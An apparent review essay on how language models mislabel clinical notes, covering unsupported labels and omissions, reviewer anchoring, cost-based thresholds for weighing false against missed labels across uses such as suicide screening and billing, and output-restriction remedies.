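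Most of the errors in the long-term care study concerned what counts as long-term care. Before the test at Johns Hopkins, Goodman and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on notes from 12 other Maryland hospitals, and it produced 21 apparent false positives. Six of those patients lived in retirement communities or independent housing for older people. In three cases the note only recommended a future placement, in three the patient needed help with daily activities, and in two the patient had stayed in an addiction facility or recovery home. The prompt may have contributed to some of these errors, because it asked for the model's "best guess" and its definition of long-term care included group homes that help with daily activities.

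Inferring a condition from a drug is an error only if the labelling rules forbid it. Doctors usually prescribe metformin for diabetes, but they also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome. Symptoms are even weaker evidence. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, a model made 18 diagnoses from symptoms alone, and three were right, compared with 29 of its other 33. A team with little time for review could therefore start with labels based only on symptoms.

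Liu and colleagues provide the most detailed count of inference errors. Their system, built from Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, labelled 20 passages that had 37 reference labels, and produced 104 apparent false positives:

| Finding | Labels | Share of 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial evidence stretched into a broader process | 31 | 29.8% |
| Added explanation or causal chain that the text lacks | 28 | 26.9% |
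| Supported by the text but missing from the reference standard | 18 | 17.3% |
| Word match | 11 | 10.6% |
| Wrong level of detail | 11 | 10.6% |
| Different kind of process | 5 | 4.8% |

Liu and colleagues describe the first two figures as shares of the true errors. But the percentages add up to 100 only if the 17.3% missing from the reference standard is included, so they are shares of all 104. The two kinds of inference account for 59 of the 86 true errors, or 69%.

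Among the word matches, the gene name "Shh" led the system to report gene expression, and the word "testis" led it to report the development of male sex organs. Labelling learning as memory is a different kind of error, which mistakes one process for another. The nearest clinical equivalent is labelling suicidal ideation as an attempt, because the two labels are related but neither is a more detailed version of the other.

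Many errors fit more than one type. A diabetes label based on metformin is an inference from a drug, but it also goes beyond the evidence. Liu and colleagues handle such overlaps by checking for error types in a fixed order. They first check whether the label is a broader or narrower version of something the text supports, then whether it belongs to a different branch of the vocabulary. If neither applies, they decide between a word match and the two kinds of inference. A hospital could use another order, but two reviewers who use different orders will get different counts from the same errors.

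The share of errors from each cause probably differs in other texts. Negation was the most common cause in the neurology notes, while Liu and colleagues have no category for it. Doctors routinely list what a patient does not have, but such lists are less common in research articles. Counting errors by cause in a sample of their own notes can help readers decide what to fix first.

The last type of error in the list, a value filled in where none was recorded, is the main problem in one part of *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* (Schipper, Belgers and colleagues, 2026). They used Qwen 2.5 14B to extract 16 signs and symptoms from Dutch emergency department reports on patients with acute abdominal pain. For the onset of pain, the options were "acute", "gradual" and "not reported", and they instructed the model to choose "not reported" unless the report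 explicitly stated one of the other two.

The model often assigned an onset even when the report did not record one. Its specificity was 0.65 with the better of two prompts, compared with 0.99 for each of two emergency physicians. Fewer than one in five reports in the full collection recorded an onset, yet the model's accuracy implies roughly 150 false onset labels in 236 reports. Schipper and colleagues correctly write that the model did not hallucinate features outside the ones they had asked for, but "acute" is still an unsupported label if the report does not describe how the pain began.

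Two other errors are harder to judge. In one report, the pain was worst 4 cm to the right of the navel. The reference label was "periumbilical" (around the navel), and the model answered "right lower quadrant". In another, the patient had pain throughout the abdomen that was more pronounced on the right. The instructions asked only for the most painful location, but the model gave both "diffuse" and "entire right abdomen". The text supports both labels, so the model gave too many labels but did not invent a finding. An error list that records only "false positive" would group this case with the made-up onsets.

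### Types of omission

Omissions take longer to review than unsupported labels. There is no quotation to start from, so the reviewer may have to read the whole note. These are the main types, again with invented sentences:

| Type | Sentence in the note | Missed label |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | N+ V−, abdomen soft. | Nausea |
| Indirect wording | Holds on to furniture when crossing the room. | Gait impairment |
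| Change over time | Pain constant at first, now comes in waves. | Intermittent pain |
| Stopping after one label | Reports cough, fever and a sore throat. | Fever, sore throat |

Abbreviations caused real omissions in at least two of the studies. In the Dutch reports, "N+" means the patient has nausea. Qwen's recall for nausea was 0.74 with a prompt that did not explain the abbreviation and 0.91 with one that did, although the prompts also differed in other ways. At the 12 Maryland hospitals, GPT-4 Turbo missed only two patients from long-term care. One patient's note used an acronym for the facility, and the other's used an informal version of its name.

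Clinical notes often describe a finding without naming it. A neurologist may write that a patient is clumsy when touching finger to nose without using the word "ataxia", the term for poor coordination.

A missing label is an omission only if the text documents the finding, since otherwise no reader could have found it. In *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes*, Shyr, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a system on notes written before a network for undiagnosed diseases began to evaluate the patient. Clinicians in the network had compiled the reference labels, so some labelled findings were probably absent from those notes. Hoelzle and colleagues reviewed 39 apparent omissions and found that 16 had no supporting documentation in the notes. In 15, the model had missed available evidence, and the other eight resulted from the instructions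 or the design of the system. The model had still marked a suspicious event, a label that falls short of recurrence, in 22 of the 39 cases.

The reference standard can also be more precise than the text. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025) mentions notes that place an injury "about a decade ago". Annotators turned such phrases into approximate dates, while the program missed them. The instructions for both annotators and models should specify whether an estimate is acceptable.

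When a symptom changes over time and the model misses a label, it is difficult to tell whether the change caused the error or the model stopped after one label. Schipper and colleagues show four reports of this kind, such as one in which pain was continuous at first and later came in attacks. Both labels applied, but the model gave only one. It may have labelled a single stage of the symptom, or it may have stopped after its first answer. Rewriting a few reports so that two findings are present at the same time would help to distinguish these explanations, because if the model still gives only one label, the change over time is not the cause.

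Software that processes a model's answers can also cause omissions. Schipper and colleagues replaced any answer outside the permitted options with "not reported", including some accurate descriptions copied from the report. Counting these as failures is fair, because a hospital database would lose the information too, but fixing them requires better matching of answers to the permitted options rather than a better model.

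### How to review the disagreements

*Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) sorts 29 errors by where the supporting evidence lies, but argues against relabelling them afterwards. To correct the labels defensibly, reviewers would have to judge the reference standard afresh, using a severity threshold already written into both the annotators' guideline and the prompt. Without such a threshold, a reviewer can accept a mild symptom that the model reported and reject an equally mild one that it did not.

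A second reader does not solve this problem. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* used two independent reviewers and an expert to settle their disagreements, but an audit still corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels it examined, largely because people differed on what counted as data sharing.

With the rules in place, two reviewers can independently read each note and judge whether it supports a given label. They should not know whether the label came from the model, the reference standard or both. The set has to include cases where the model and the reference standard agreed, because otherwise the reviewers would know that every label was disputed. A third person decides the cases where the reviewers disagree.

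Hoelzle and colleagues used a less labor-intensive procedure with several stages. A computer scientist located the model's quoted evidence in the records, and a trained analyst confirmed the finding. They stopped there if the model was clearly wrong, and sent the remaining 96 of the 134 cases to a thoracic radiologist, who looked at the patients' scans and confirmed 64 recurrences that the registry had missed or recorded wrongly. After this correction, the F1 for identifying patients with a recurrence rose from 72.9% to 84.6% on inpatient progress notes.

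This saves a specialist's time, but it is not blind, and nobody checked the apparent omissions against scans. A scan can show that the cancer had returned, which is what a registry needs to know, but the model was not given the scan, so a scan can't show whether the text supports the label. If a model guesses a recurrence from weak evidence and the guess is right, the label is true of the patient but still unsupported by the text.

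#### Quotations

Having the model quote its evidence makes review faster. Software can check whether the quotation occurs in the note, but that does not show whether the label is correct. Goodman and colleagues examined 117 of the model's explanations, including those for all the disagreements at both sites. Every quotation was accurate, but up to 30 of the answers were wrong. In one case, the model correctly quoted that a patient was "found by caregiver" but took this as a sign of long-term care.

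A correct label can also come with a faulty quotation. To choose a model, Hoelzle and colleagues had several candidates extract a standard lung-screening category from radiology reports. The models that followed the output format always gave the right category. But 9.1% of one model's outputs, and 25.5% of another's, contained a quotation that was not in the report word for word or did not match the category. So a faulty quotation is a reason to read the note, but not enough reason to delete the label.

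#### Deleting the evidence

A quotation also does not prove that the model used that passage. A reviewer can test this by deleting the quoted sentence and running the model again. In the invented note about the man with suicidal thoughts and scars from a kitchen fire, this would mean deleting the sentence about the scars. If the false self-injury label disappears, the model probably misread the scars. If the label remains, the model may be inferring self-injury from the suicidal thoughts, in which case an instruction about scars would not help.

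A label can persist after a sentence is deleted because another sentence supports it, so the reviewer has to delete every relevant passage. A label can also disappear by chance, since models do not always give the same answer twice. To guard against this, the reviewer can run both versions several times and also delete an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison. The test shows what the label depends on, but the reviewer must still judge whether the deleted sentence was good evidence.

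When the model misses a label, the reviewer can give it only the sentence that supports that label. If the model then assigns the label, the length of the note or the other labels probably caused the omission. If it still misses the label, the sentence's wording is the likely cause.

#### Correcting the scores

A fair correction requires four numbers. Let $a$ be the share of agreed positives that the text does not support, and $b$ the share of apparent false positives that it does support. Let $c$ be the share of apparent omissions that are real, and $d$ the share of agreed negatives where both the model and the people missed a supported label. The numbers of supported labels that the model gave ($S$) and missed ($M$) are then

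$$S = (1-a)\,TP + b\,FP \qquad M = c\,FN + d\,TN$$

and the corrected scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{S}{S+M}$$

Reviewing only the apparent false positives gives $b$ and leaves the other three unknown. In the multiple-sclerosis study, $b$ is 45 out of 83. If every agreement was right and every omission real, precision is 0.89 and recall 0.93. If a review of the agreements had instead found that 5% of the 262 agreed positives were unsupported and 1% of the 1,333 agreed negatives had a missed label, precision would be 0.85. The correction would then have lowered pooled recall from 0.92 to 0.89.

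The 1,333 agreed negatives matter because even if only 1% of them were missed labels, that would add 13 omissions, more than half the number already known. Reviewers can check a random sample instead of all of them. If they check 300 and find no missed labels, the true share of missed labels among the agreed negatives is probably below 1%.

### When reviewers can see the model's labels

Reviewers who see a model's answer before forming their own may drift towards it, an effect known as anchoring. This could have affected both the labelling and the review in the German stroke registry study by Asperger and colleagues. A neurology resident labelled 1,000 free-text entries in a program that displayed labels from GPT-5.2. A senior neurologist then reviewed the resident's labels, again with the model's labels visible.

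With the second of two prompts, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 88.3% against the resident's labels and 92.4% against the reviewed ones. The entries and the prompt were the same, so the 4.1-point gain came from changes to the reference standard. Some of these changes were surely corrections, and others may have been anchoring. Nobody labelled the entries independently, so the number of each is unknown. The 88.3% may also be inflated, because the resident had already seen the labels of a closely related model.

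The researchers checked a further 300 entries more carefully. Two clinicians labelled each entry independently, and the program saved their answers before it displayed GPT-5.4's labels. The clinicians then agreed on final labels while able to see GPT-5.4's. Measured against these final labels, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 96.5% and Qwen 3.5 27B had 90.5%. The two models had been only 1.4 points apart on the first 1,000 entries.

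Anchoring could explain why the gap grew to six points, since the clinicians had seen GPT-5.4's labels but not Qwen's. But the samples also differed. The second deliberately included more entries with rare labels, though the researchers weighted the scores to allow for this. Asperger and colleagues caution that the comparison between the models may be biased.

Scoring each model against the clinicians' saved first labels as well as the consensus would show how much the scores changed after the clinicians saw the model's labels. It would not show whether the clinicians were correcting their own errors or anchoring on the model's answers. To test that, a team could include some labels it knows to be wrong among those it shows. If reviewers accept many of them, they are probably accepting the model's own mistakes too.

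## Weighing a false label against a missed one

Precision, recall and F1 don't measure the harm that errors do, which depends on the label and how it is used. A clinician may read a false label and dismiss it, or the label may go straight into a record that other software acts on. Once a team has estimated the harm from each kind of error, it can use simple arithmetic to decide when a model should assign a label and which of two systems to choose. Estimating the harm is harder. Most evidence about it comes from AI-written notes and AI medical advice rather than from labels, and some of the clearest cases don't involve AI.

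### What a false label can lead to

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the man's medical record contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary listed chest pain, likely angina and type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

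A person had reviewed this summary. According to a representative of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the reviewer spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The error was found when a nurse questioned the diagnosis at the man's routine blood test. The false label got past the review, but it left an entry and a letter that someone could question later.

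Other false entries last longer. In *Patient and caregiver perceptions of electronic health records interoperability in the NHS*, a focus group study, patients often described wrong information that persisted and followed them through their care. Some disliked being the last check on their own records because they lacked the medical knowledge for it. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note. One scribe left "null" out of the test result "null demyelination", and the patient received a false diagnosis. Demyelination is a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis.

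A false diagnosis can lead to unnecessary treatment. Laboratories in England had to rerun at least 55,000 blood tests because of faulty machines, according to The Independent's *Error means 55,000 patients require diabetes retests after potential misdiagnoses* (2025). Some patients had been wrongly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Medical Brief's *New tests for 55 000 UK diabetes patients after diagnostic error* adds that some of them were prescribed metformin they did not need. The error did not involve a language model, but a doctor who trusted a model's false diabetes label could write the same prescription.

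A false label can also stop treatment that a patient needs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and a scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. With a real patient, that entry could have stopped aspirin being given for a suspected heart attack. Digital Health News' *Thousands of patient records reviewed after GP coding errors* reports that some patients would not get follow-up invitations because their records had codes for vaccines they never received. The government said there was no evidence so far that this had harmed anyone.

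A single fault can affect many people. An error during a software update at a Scottish hospital put false entries about cancer or endometriosis into letters to 386 patients, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *IT error leads to cancer misdiagnoses in Scotland*. A language model that regularly mistakes suicidal ideation for an attempt would similarly repeat its error across a hospital.

Some labels also carry stigma. A false record of drug abuse could make doctors reluctant to prescribe painkillers, and a false record of a suicide attempt could affect how staff interpret a patient's later complaints. These effects are plausible but hard to document, because a chart rarely shows that a doctor took the patient less seriously.

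Labels can trigger alerts as well. Many programs that warn doctors about risks rely on coded entries in the patient's problem list, as *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* explains. A false diagnosis can therefore produce a warning about a drug the patient could safely take. If staff see many such warnings, they may start to dismiss the useful ones too.

### What a missed label can lead to

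When a diagnosis hasn't been entered, the same programs can't check a drug against it, so they give no warning. *Assessing the accuracy of an inter-institutional automated patient-specific health problem list* cites research in which existing conditions played a part in drug interactions in more than 20% of patients in an emergency department.

A large NHS failure shows how long a gap in patient records can go unnoticed. North East London ICB's *Action Required* (2025), a message from a local NHS body to family doctors (GPs), says that 5,261 people had not received invitations to one or more screening programmes because their GP registrations were incomplete. The programmes covered bowel, breast and cervical cancer and abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. According to Digital Health News' *More than 5,000 vital NHS screenings missed due to IT oversight*,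 the NHS learned of the problem after a few patients told their GPs they had not been invited. Unlike the man in London, who had a puzzling letter to ask about, most of these people had no reason to suspect a problem.

The missing item there was a registration rather than a diagnosis, but a missed label that controls invitations or follow-up would go unnoticed in the same way. Omissions in AI-written notes can also carry over into the labels. One of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested left out the doctor's working diagnosis in 22 consultations. In one of these, the note included the advice for gastroenteritis but did not name the illness. A labelling system that read this note might leave out gastroenteritis, which would be correct if judged only against the text.

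### Do reviewers catch the errors?

False labels are easier to check than omissions, but reviewers still miss many errors. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

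Reviewers did better in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. An audit of 50 AI drafts found one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and only the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but many were probably unimportant, because physicians who wrote the same notes by hand had left out the same item in 21 of 36 comparisons.

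AI reviewers detect omissions less reliably than added or altered content. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave models a consultation transcript and two versions of the note, one with a planted error, and had them score each version. Random guessing would give the faulty note the lower score half the time. Across eight task setups, the models did so in 79% to 94% of cases when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

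Fox and colleagues also cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. Reviewers can notice an omission if they read the source, but not if they see only the labels a model assigned, so the usual claim that false labels are "visible" and omissions are not depends on what the hospital gives its reviewers to read.

### How often are the errors serious?

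Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, compared the severity of the two errors in AI-written notes. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note for support in the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript for relevant content that the note had left out. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Dividing their totals by 450 gives the last two rows:

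| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of 191) | 286 (16.7% of 1,712) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

There were nine omissions for every hallucination, even though the omission rate (3.45%) was only about twice the hallucination rate (1.47%). The omission rate is a percentage of transcript sentences, while the hallucination rate is a percentage of note sentences, and the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes.

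Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, which is true of a single error, since a hallucination was 2.6 times as likely to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 3.4 to 1. A hospital deciding which error to avoid in a doubtful case needs to know how likely each type of error is to be major, but it needs the totals to find out where most of the harm comes from.

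The totals also depend on which prompts the researchers tried. The 450 notes came from 25 consultations, each summarised in 18 ways, and one unsuccessful method produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations.

These figures are only an analogy for labelling. A summary is supposed to leave out most of a conversation, so many of its omissions will be minor. A label list contains only items that someone considered worth recording, so missing one is probably serious more often. The sentences around a false statement in a note may also contradict it, whereas a false 1 in the column for suicide attempts has no context.

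#### An audit by severity

Hallucinations vary in severity, so their overall rate can be a poor measure of harm. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one that could alter treatment. Most of the others involved citations the researchers could not verify.

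The gap between the models also depended on the measure. Overall hallucination rates ranged from 73% to 100%, while rates of clinically consequential errors ranged from 10% to 16%. A clinic that chose the model with the lowest overall rate would mostly have been selecting for better citations.

Allaf and Ozcan defined the severity levels themselves and applied them after their main analysis. Under other definitions, the overall rate was 2.1 to 7.9 times the consequential rate, so the gap remained but its size is uncertain. Their questions were also unusually hard, since 45 mentioned something that does not exist, such as an invented treatment protocol, and those 45 led to 60 of the 65 consequential answers. The audit did not cover omissions.

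Unsupported labels also differ in severity. Writing "bacterial pneumonia" when the note says only "pneumonia" is an unsupported label, and so is a made-up aspirin allergy, but the false allergy could kill someone. Counting the two errors equally would hide that difference.

Published audits do little to predict which error a hospital will see more often. Fox and colleagues note that omissions make up 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits of AI notes but only 23% in their own. When they had a model review a sample of suspected errors again with more lenient instructions, the share it accepted as errors rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Differences between reviewers' standards could therefore explain much of the disagreement between audits.

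### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a label has a probability $p$ of being correct. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false label and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a missed one. Assigning the label has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, because it does harm only if it is wrong. Leaving it out has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Assigning it is therefore better when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

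If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false label, the probability threshold for assigning the label is 1/21, or about 0.05. If the two are equally harmful, it is 0.5, and if a false label is three times as harmful as a miss, it is 0.75. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to quantify the harm of a missed suicide attempt on its own. It is enough to ask clinicians how many false labels they would accept to find one more true case.

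Anyone weighing a false label against a missed one will have to rely largely on judgement, because few researchers have had the chance to observe what either error does to patients. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 78 studies and found that only nine described use in real clinical settings.

The rule also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in ten of the labels given a probability of 10% should be correct. The probabilities a model computes while writing a list don't work this way, because they are divided among the labels that could come next. A team would have to check the model's probabilities against labelled notes before applying a threshold of 0.05.

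Tuning a system for F1 also sets the relative weight of misses and false labels, even if nobody chose that weight. The threshold is half the system's F1, so tuning at an F1 of 0.70 gives a miss about 1.9 times the weight of a false label. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed 0.5, and a false label never gets more weight than a miss. That makes F1 a poor target for a system that writes allergies or diagnoses into records without review.

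#### Choosing between two systems

The same costs can decide between finished systems. Suppose two systems label the same notes. System A adds 35 false labels and misses 10 true ones, while system B adds 10 and misses 22:

| System | False labels | Omissions | Total cost if a false label costs 1 and a miss 10 | Total cost if each costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 10 | 135 | 225 |
| B | 10 | 22 | 230 | 160 |

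A makes 25 more false labels than B but misses 12 fewer correct ones, so A is better if a miss is more than 25/12, or about 2.1, times as bad as a false label, and B is better if it is less. A doctor who thinks a miss is five times as bad and one who thinks it is fifty times as bad should therefore both choose A.

In the study of 29 conditions, Llama 3.3 70B produced roughly 340 more false positives than GPT-4 and missed about 245 fewer reference labels. Llama would be the better choice of the two if a missed label is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a false one. This assumes that the reference standard is correct and that every condition matters equally.

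If conditions differ in importance, each label $j$ can have its own costs:

$$\text{total cost} = \sum_j \left(C_{FP,j}\,FP_j + C_{FN,j}\,FN_j\right)$$

A hospital might give more weight to a missed suicide attempt than to a missed exposure to another person's suicide. It should set these weights before it sees the results, because afterwards it could easily choose weights that favour a system it already likes.

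### Rare labels

A system with the same recall and specificity can be useful for a common label and nearly useless for a rare one. The table shows what happens in 10,000 notes with a recall of 95% and a specificity of 97%:

| | Label in 2% of notes | Label in 20% of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that support the label | 200 | 2,000 |
| True labels given | 190 | 1,900 |
| Omissions | 10 | 100 |
| False labels | 294 | 240 |
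| Precision | 39% | 89% |
| Predicted-to-true ratio | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The number of false labels hardly changes, because most notes lack the label in both cases. But at 2% prevalence there are only 190 true labels to set against them. With $\pi$ for prevalence, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \pi}{\text{recall} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

If a false label and a missed one are equally harmful, the system does more harm than good at 2% prevalence, because it makes 304 errors while a program that never gave the label would make 200. The system is better only if a miss is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as a false label. More generally, using a system's labels is better than having none when its precision exceeds $C_{FP}/(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$, where $C_{FP}$ is the harm from a false label and $C_{FN}$ the harm from a miss. If misses are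 20 times as harmful, a precision of 5% is enough.

A hospital could see this fall in precision if it tested a system on a psychiatric ward, where suicide attempts are common, and then used it throughout the hospital.

### How the use changes the costs

#### Suicide-risk screening

When a clinician follows up every flag, a false label may add only a few minutes of reading, while a miss may leave a suicidal patient without help. A threshold near 0.05 is easiest to justify here, and the over-labelling that Huang and colleagues saw in psychiatric notes would do less harm than in most other uses.

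How low the threshold should be depends on how good the follow-up is. Let $r$ be the cost of reviewing one label, $q$ the share of false labels that reviewers catch, $h$ the harm from a false label that remains, and $m$ the harm from a miss. If reviewers never reject a true label, assigning one is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{r+(1-q)h}{m+(1-q)h}$$

With illustrative values of $r=0.5$, $h=5$ and $m=10$, the threshold is 0.05 if reviewers catch every false label. It rises to 0.21 if they catch 60%, which is roughly the best rate the simulation with AI-drafted messages would suggest. With no review, $r$ is zero and the threshold is 0.33. A threshold of 0.05 makes sense only if reviewers catch almost every false label.

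Staff also need enough time to read the flagged notes. At 2% prevalence, the system described above flags 484 notes. If staff can read only 250 of them, in no particular order, they will find about 98 of the 200 patients. A stricter setting with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99% flags 258 notes, and staff who read 250 of those will find about 155 patients. They find more patients despite the lower recall because they spend less time on false labels. Ranking the flags by probability would reduce this problem if the probabilities are reliable.

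#### Problem lists

The problem list in a patient's record summarises their main conditions. *Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record* names both errors among the list's greatest weaknesses, with major problems left off and minor or inactive ones piling up until it is hard to use. A high threshold makes sense if a system adds labels automatically, because no one checks a false diagnosis before other doctors and alert programs start to rely on it.

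The number of notes per patient also matters. If a system lists a condition whenever it finds it in any note, combining notes makes false labels more likely and misses less likely. Suppose errors are independent. For a patient with ten notes and no diabetes, a specificity of 97% gives a 26% chance of at least one false diabetes label. A real condition often appears in several notes. If three notes mention a patient's diabetes, a system with 80% recall would miss it in all three less than 1% of the time. Errors on the same patient probably resemble each other, so both effects will be smaller in practice.

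#### Research cohorts

The right balance for a research cohort depends on the study. If researchers plan to read each record before inviting a patient, false labels add some reading time, whereas a missed patient is never invited. If they will use the labels directly to compare treatments, false labels put people without the disease in the group. Missed labels can also distort the comparison if the missed patients differ from the others, for example by having milder illness.

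When estimating how common a condition is, false and missed labels can cancel out, so a ratio of predicted to true cases near 1 is enough even if the total includes some patients who don't have the condition.

The same system can serve several of these purposes at different thresholds. *Measuring problem prescription opioid use among patients receiving long-term opioid analgesic treatment* describes an algorithm with separate thresholds for high sensitivity, high specificity, high precision, and a balance of sensitivity and precision.

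#### Billing codes

In billing, the two errors can harm different parties. A false code can make an insurer pay for a condition the patient did not have, and the hospital may have to return the money after an audit. A missed code usually loses the hospital income. A hospital that considered only its short-term revenue would have reason to prefer false codes to missed ones, so an outside auditor might weigh the two errors quite differently.

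Existing codes are often missing or wrong. Across the studies reviewed in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, the middle half of the results ranged from 44.0% to 91.4% for sensitivity and from 59.4% to 91.1% for precision. A model that misses some codes may still do better than current practice, but that would not make its unsupported codes acceptable.

#### Adverse-event surveillance

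Surveillance is used to detect harm from drugs or devices, and this harm is often rare. Missing even a few cases can delay the discovery of a problem, so a low threshold for applying a label makes sense as long as someone confirms each case. Without confirmation, false labels could make a useful drug appear dangerous and lead patients to stop taking it.

Missed labels are also hard to measure. *Performance of claims-based algorithms for identifying incident thyroid cancer*, a study of patients taking diabetes drugs, notes that measuring true sensitivity requires reviewing the records of patients the algorithm did not flag.

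### Should a system lean towards over-prediction?

The case for over-prediction rests partly on research into AI medical advice, where omissions are the larger problem. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models and clinical AI tools on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. In *IatroBench* (2026), all six models had higher average harm scores for what they omitted than for what they added.

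The pattern was especially strong for suicide. Ni, Qadir and colleagues put 2,075 mental health questions to Llama 3.3 70B (*Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, 2026). Of the model's answers about crises and suicidality, 36.2% omitted important guidance, such as where to get urgent help, and 4.3% contained a hallucination. If labelling systems fail in the same way, they will miss the patients who most need attention.

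But advice differs from labelling, because an adviser has to think of every useful action, while a labelling system only has to report what a note supports. The totals also reflect how cautious the models were. Nearly all of Wu and colleagues' models had lower recall than precision, so one would expect omissions to cause most of the harm. These studies do not show that a labelling system should add more labels when it already gives 1.4 times as many as it should.

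The other argument for over-prediction is that people can remove false labels but cannot review labels that aren't there. This is a good argument where reviewers read the note and have time to do it properly, but weaker where they skim a list and click "accept". Extra labels help patients only if someone acts on the true ones, and Wu and colleagues also found that doctors working with AI often left out valuable recommendations that the AI had given them.

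Over-prediction does not always improve recall. On heart and lung symptoms, Llama 3.3 70B added far more false labels than gpt-oss-120B without missing fewer true ones, so no relative weighting of the two errors would favour Llama there. Lowering the threshold for assigning a label can find more patients, but a model that ignores "denies" or guesses a diagnosis from a drug may add false labels without finding any more.

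Over-prediction is a reasonable choice for screening and surveillance if it finds more true cases and people check every label against the note before anyone acts on it. For automatic entries in a patient's record, a hospital should give false labels at least as much weight as misses unless it can show that missing the condition is worse than recording it falsely. A hospital that uses one model for both purposes should set a separate threshold for each and keep unchecked screening flags out of the problem list.

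## Reducing unsupported labels without losing true ones

Most methods for reducing unsupported labels remove labels, so they remove some correct ones too. In one experiment with psychiatric cases, a second check deleted 54 false diagnoses and three correct ones from one model's answers. The same check deleted eight false diagnoses and nine correct ones from a stronger model's answers. Clearer rules and further training can reduce both unsupported and missed labels, though rules sometimes reduce one error while increasing the other.

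The remedies below are ordered roughly from least to most work. After each change, developers should recount both unsupported and missed labels on the same labelled notes.

### Allowing only valid labels

Software can eliminate invented labels in two ways. It can delete any label that is not on the permitted list after the model has written it, or it can block every token that would not lead to a permitted label while the model is writing.

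When the code list is long, the model also needs to be given the relevant part of it. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on a primary care code list of about 1,300 categories. The test used 437 short expressions in Brazilian Portuguese, such as "dor coluna" (back pain), that people had typed into a search engine for these codes. Each model received an expression and the top search results for it (10 to 200), and had to return the best code, or nothing if none fitted.

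With the search results in the prompt, most models almost never invented a code. The smallest models still had trouble, and one with 1.5 billion parameters got worse as the list of results grew, its F1 falling from 0.51 with ten results to 0.13 with 100.

Valid but wrong codes remained common. GPT-4.5 had the highest F1, 0.87, but 19% of the codes it gave were wrong. In about six out of seven of those cases, the search results included a correct code, so a better search engine would not have helped much. A program that always took the first search result had an F1 of 0.80.

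Most models also tended not to leave the answer blank, although the prompt allowed it. For example, the query "inguinal" (in the groin) is too vague to code, but one small model labeled it groin pain.

The published recall is inflated because de Almeida and colleagues counted an omission only when a model returned nothing. They counted a wrong code only as a false positive, even though the right code was also missing. GPT-4.5's recall of 0.94 would be about 0.79 if wrong codes also counted as omissions.

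Restricting the output to listed labels can hide an error. For example, a model might label the death of a patient's father from cancer as "bereavement", which is not on the list. If the software blocks that word, the model may choose "exposure to suicide" instead, which looks like any other valid label. Including "none of these" among the options lets the model reject all the listed labels. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, a study of brain tumour operations, found that non-existent codes and real codes used wrongly were about equally common, so a filter for invalid codes would have caught only about half of those errors.

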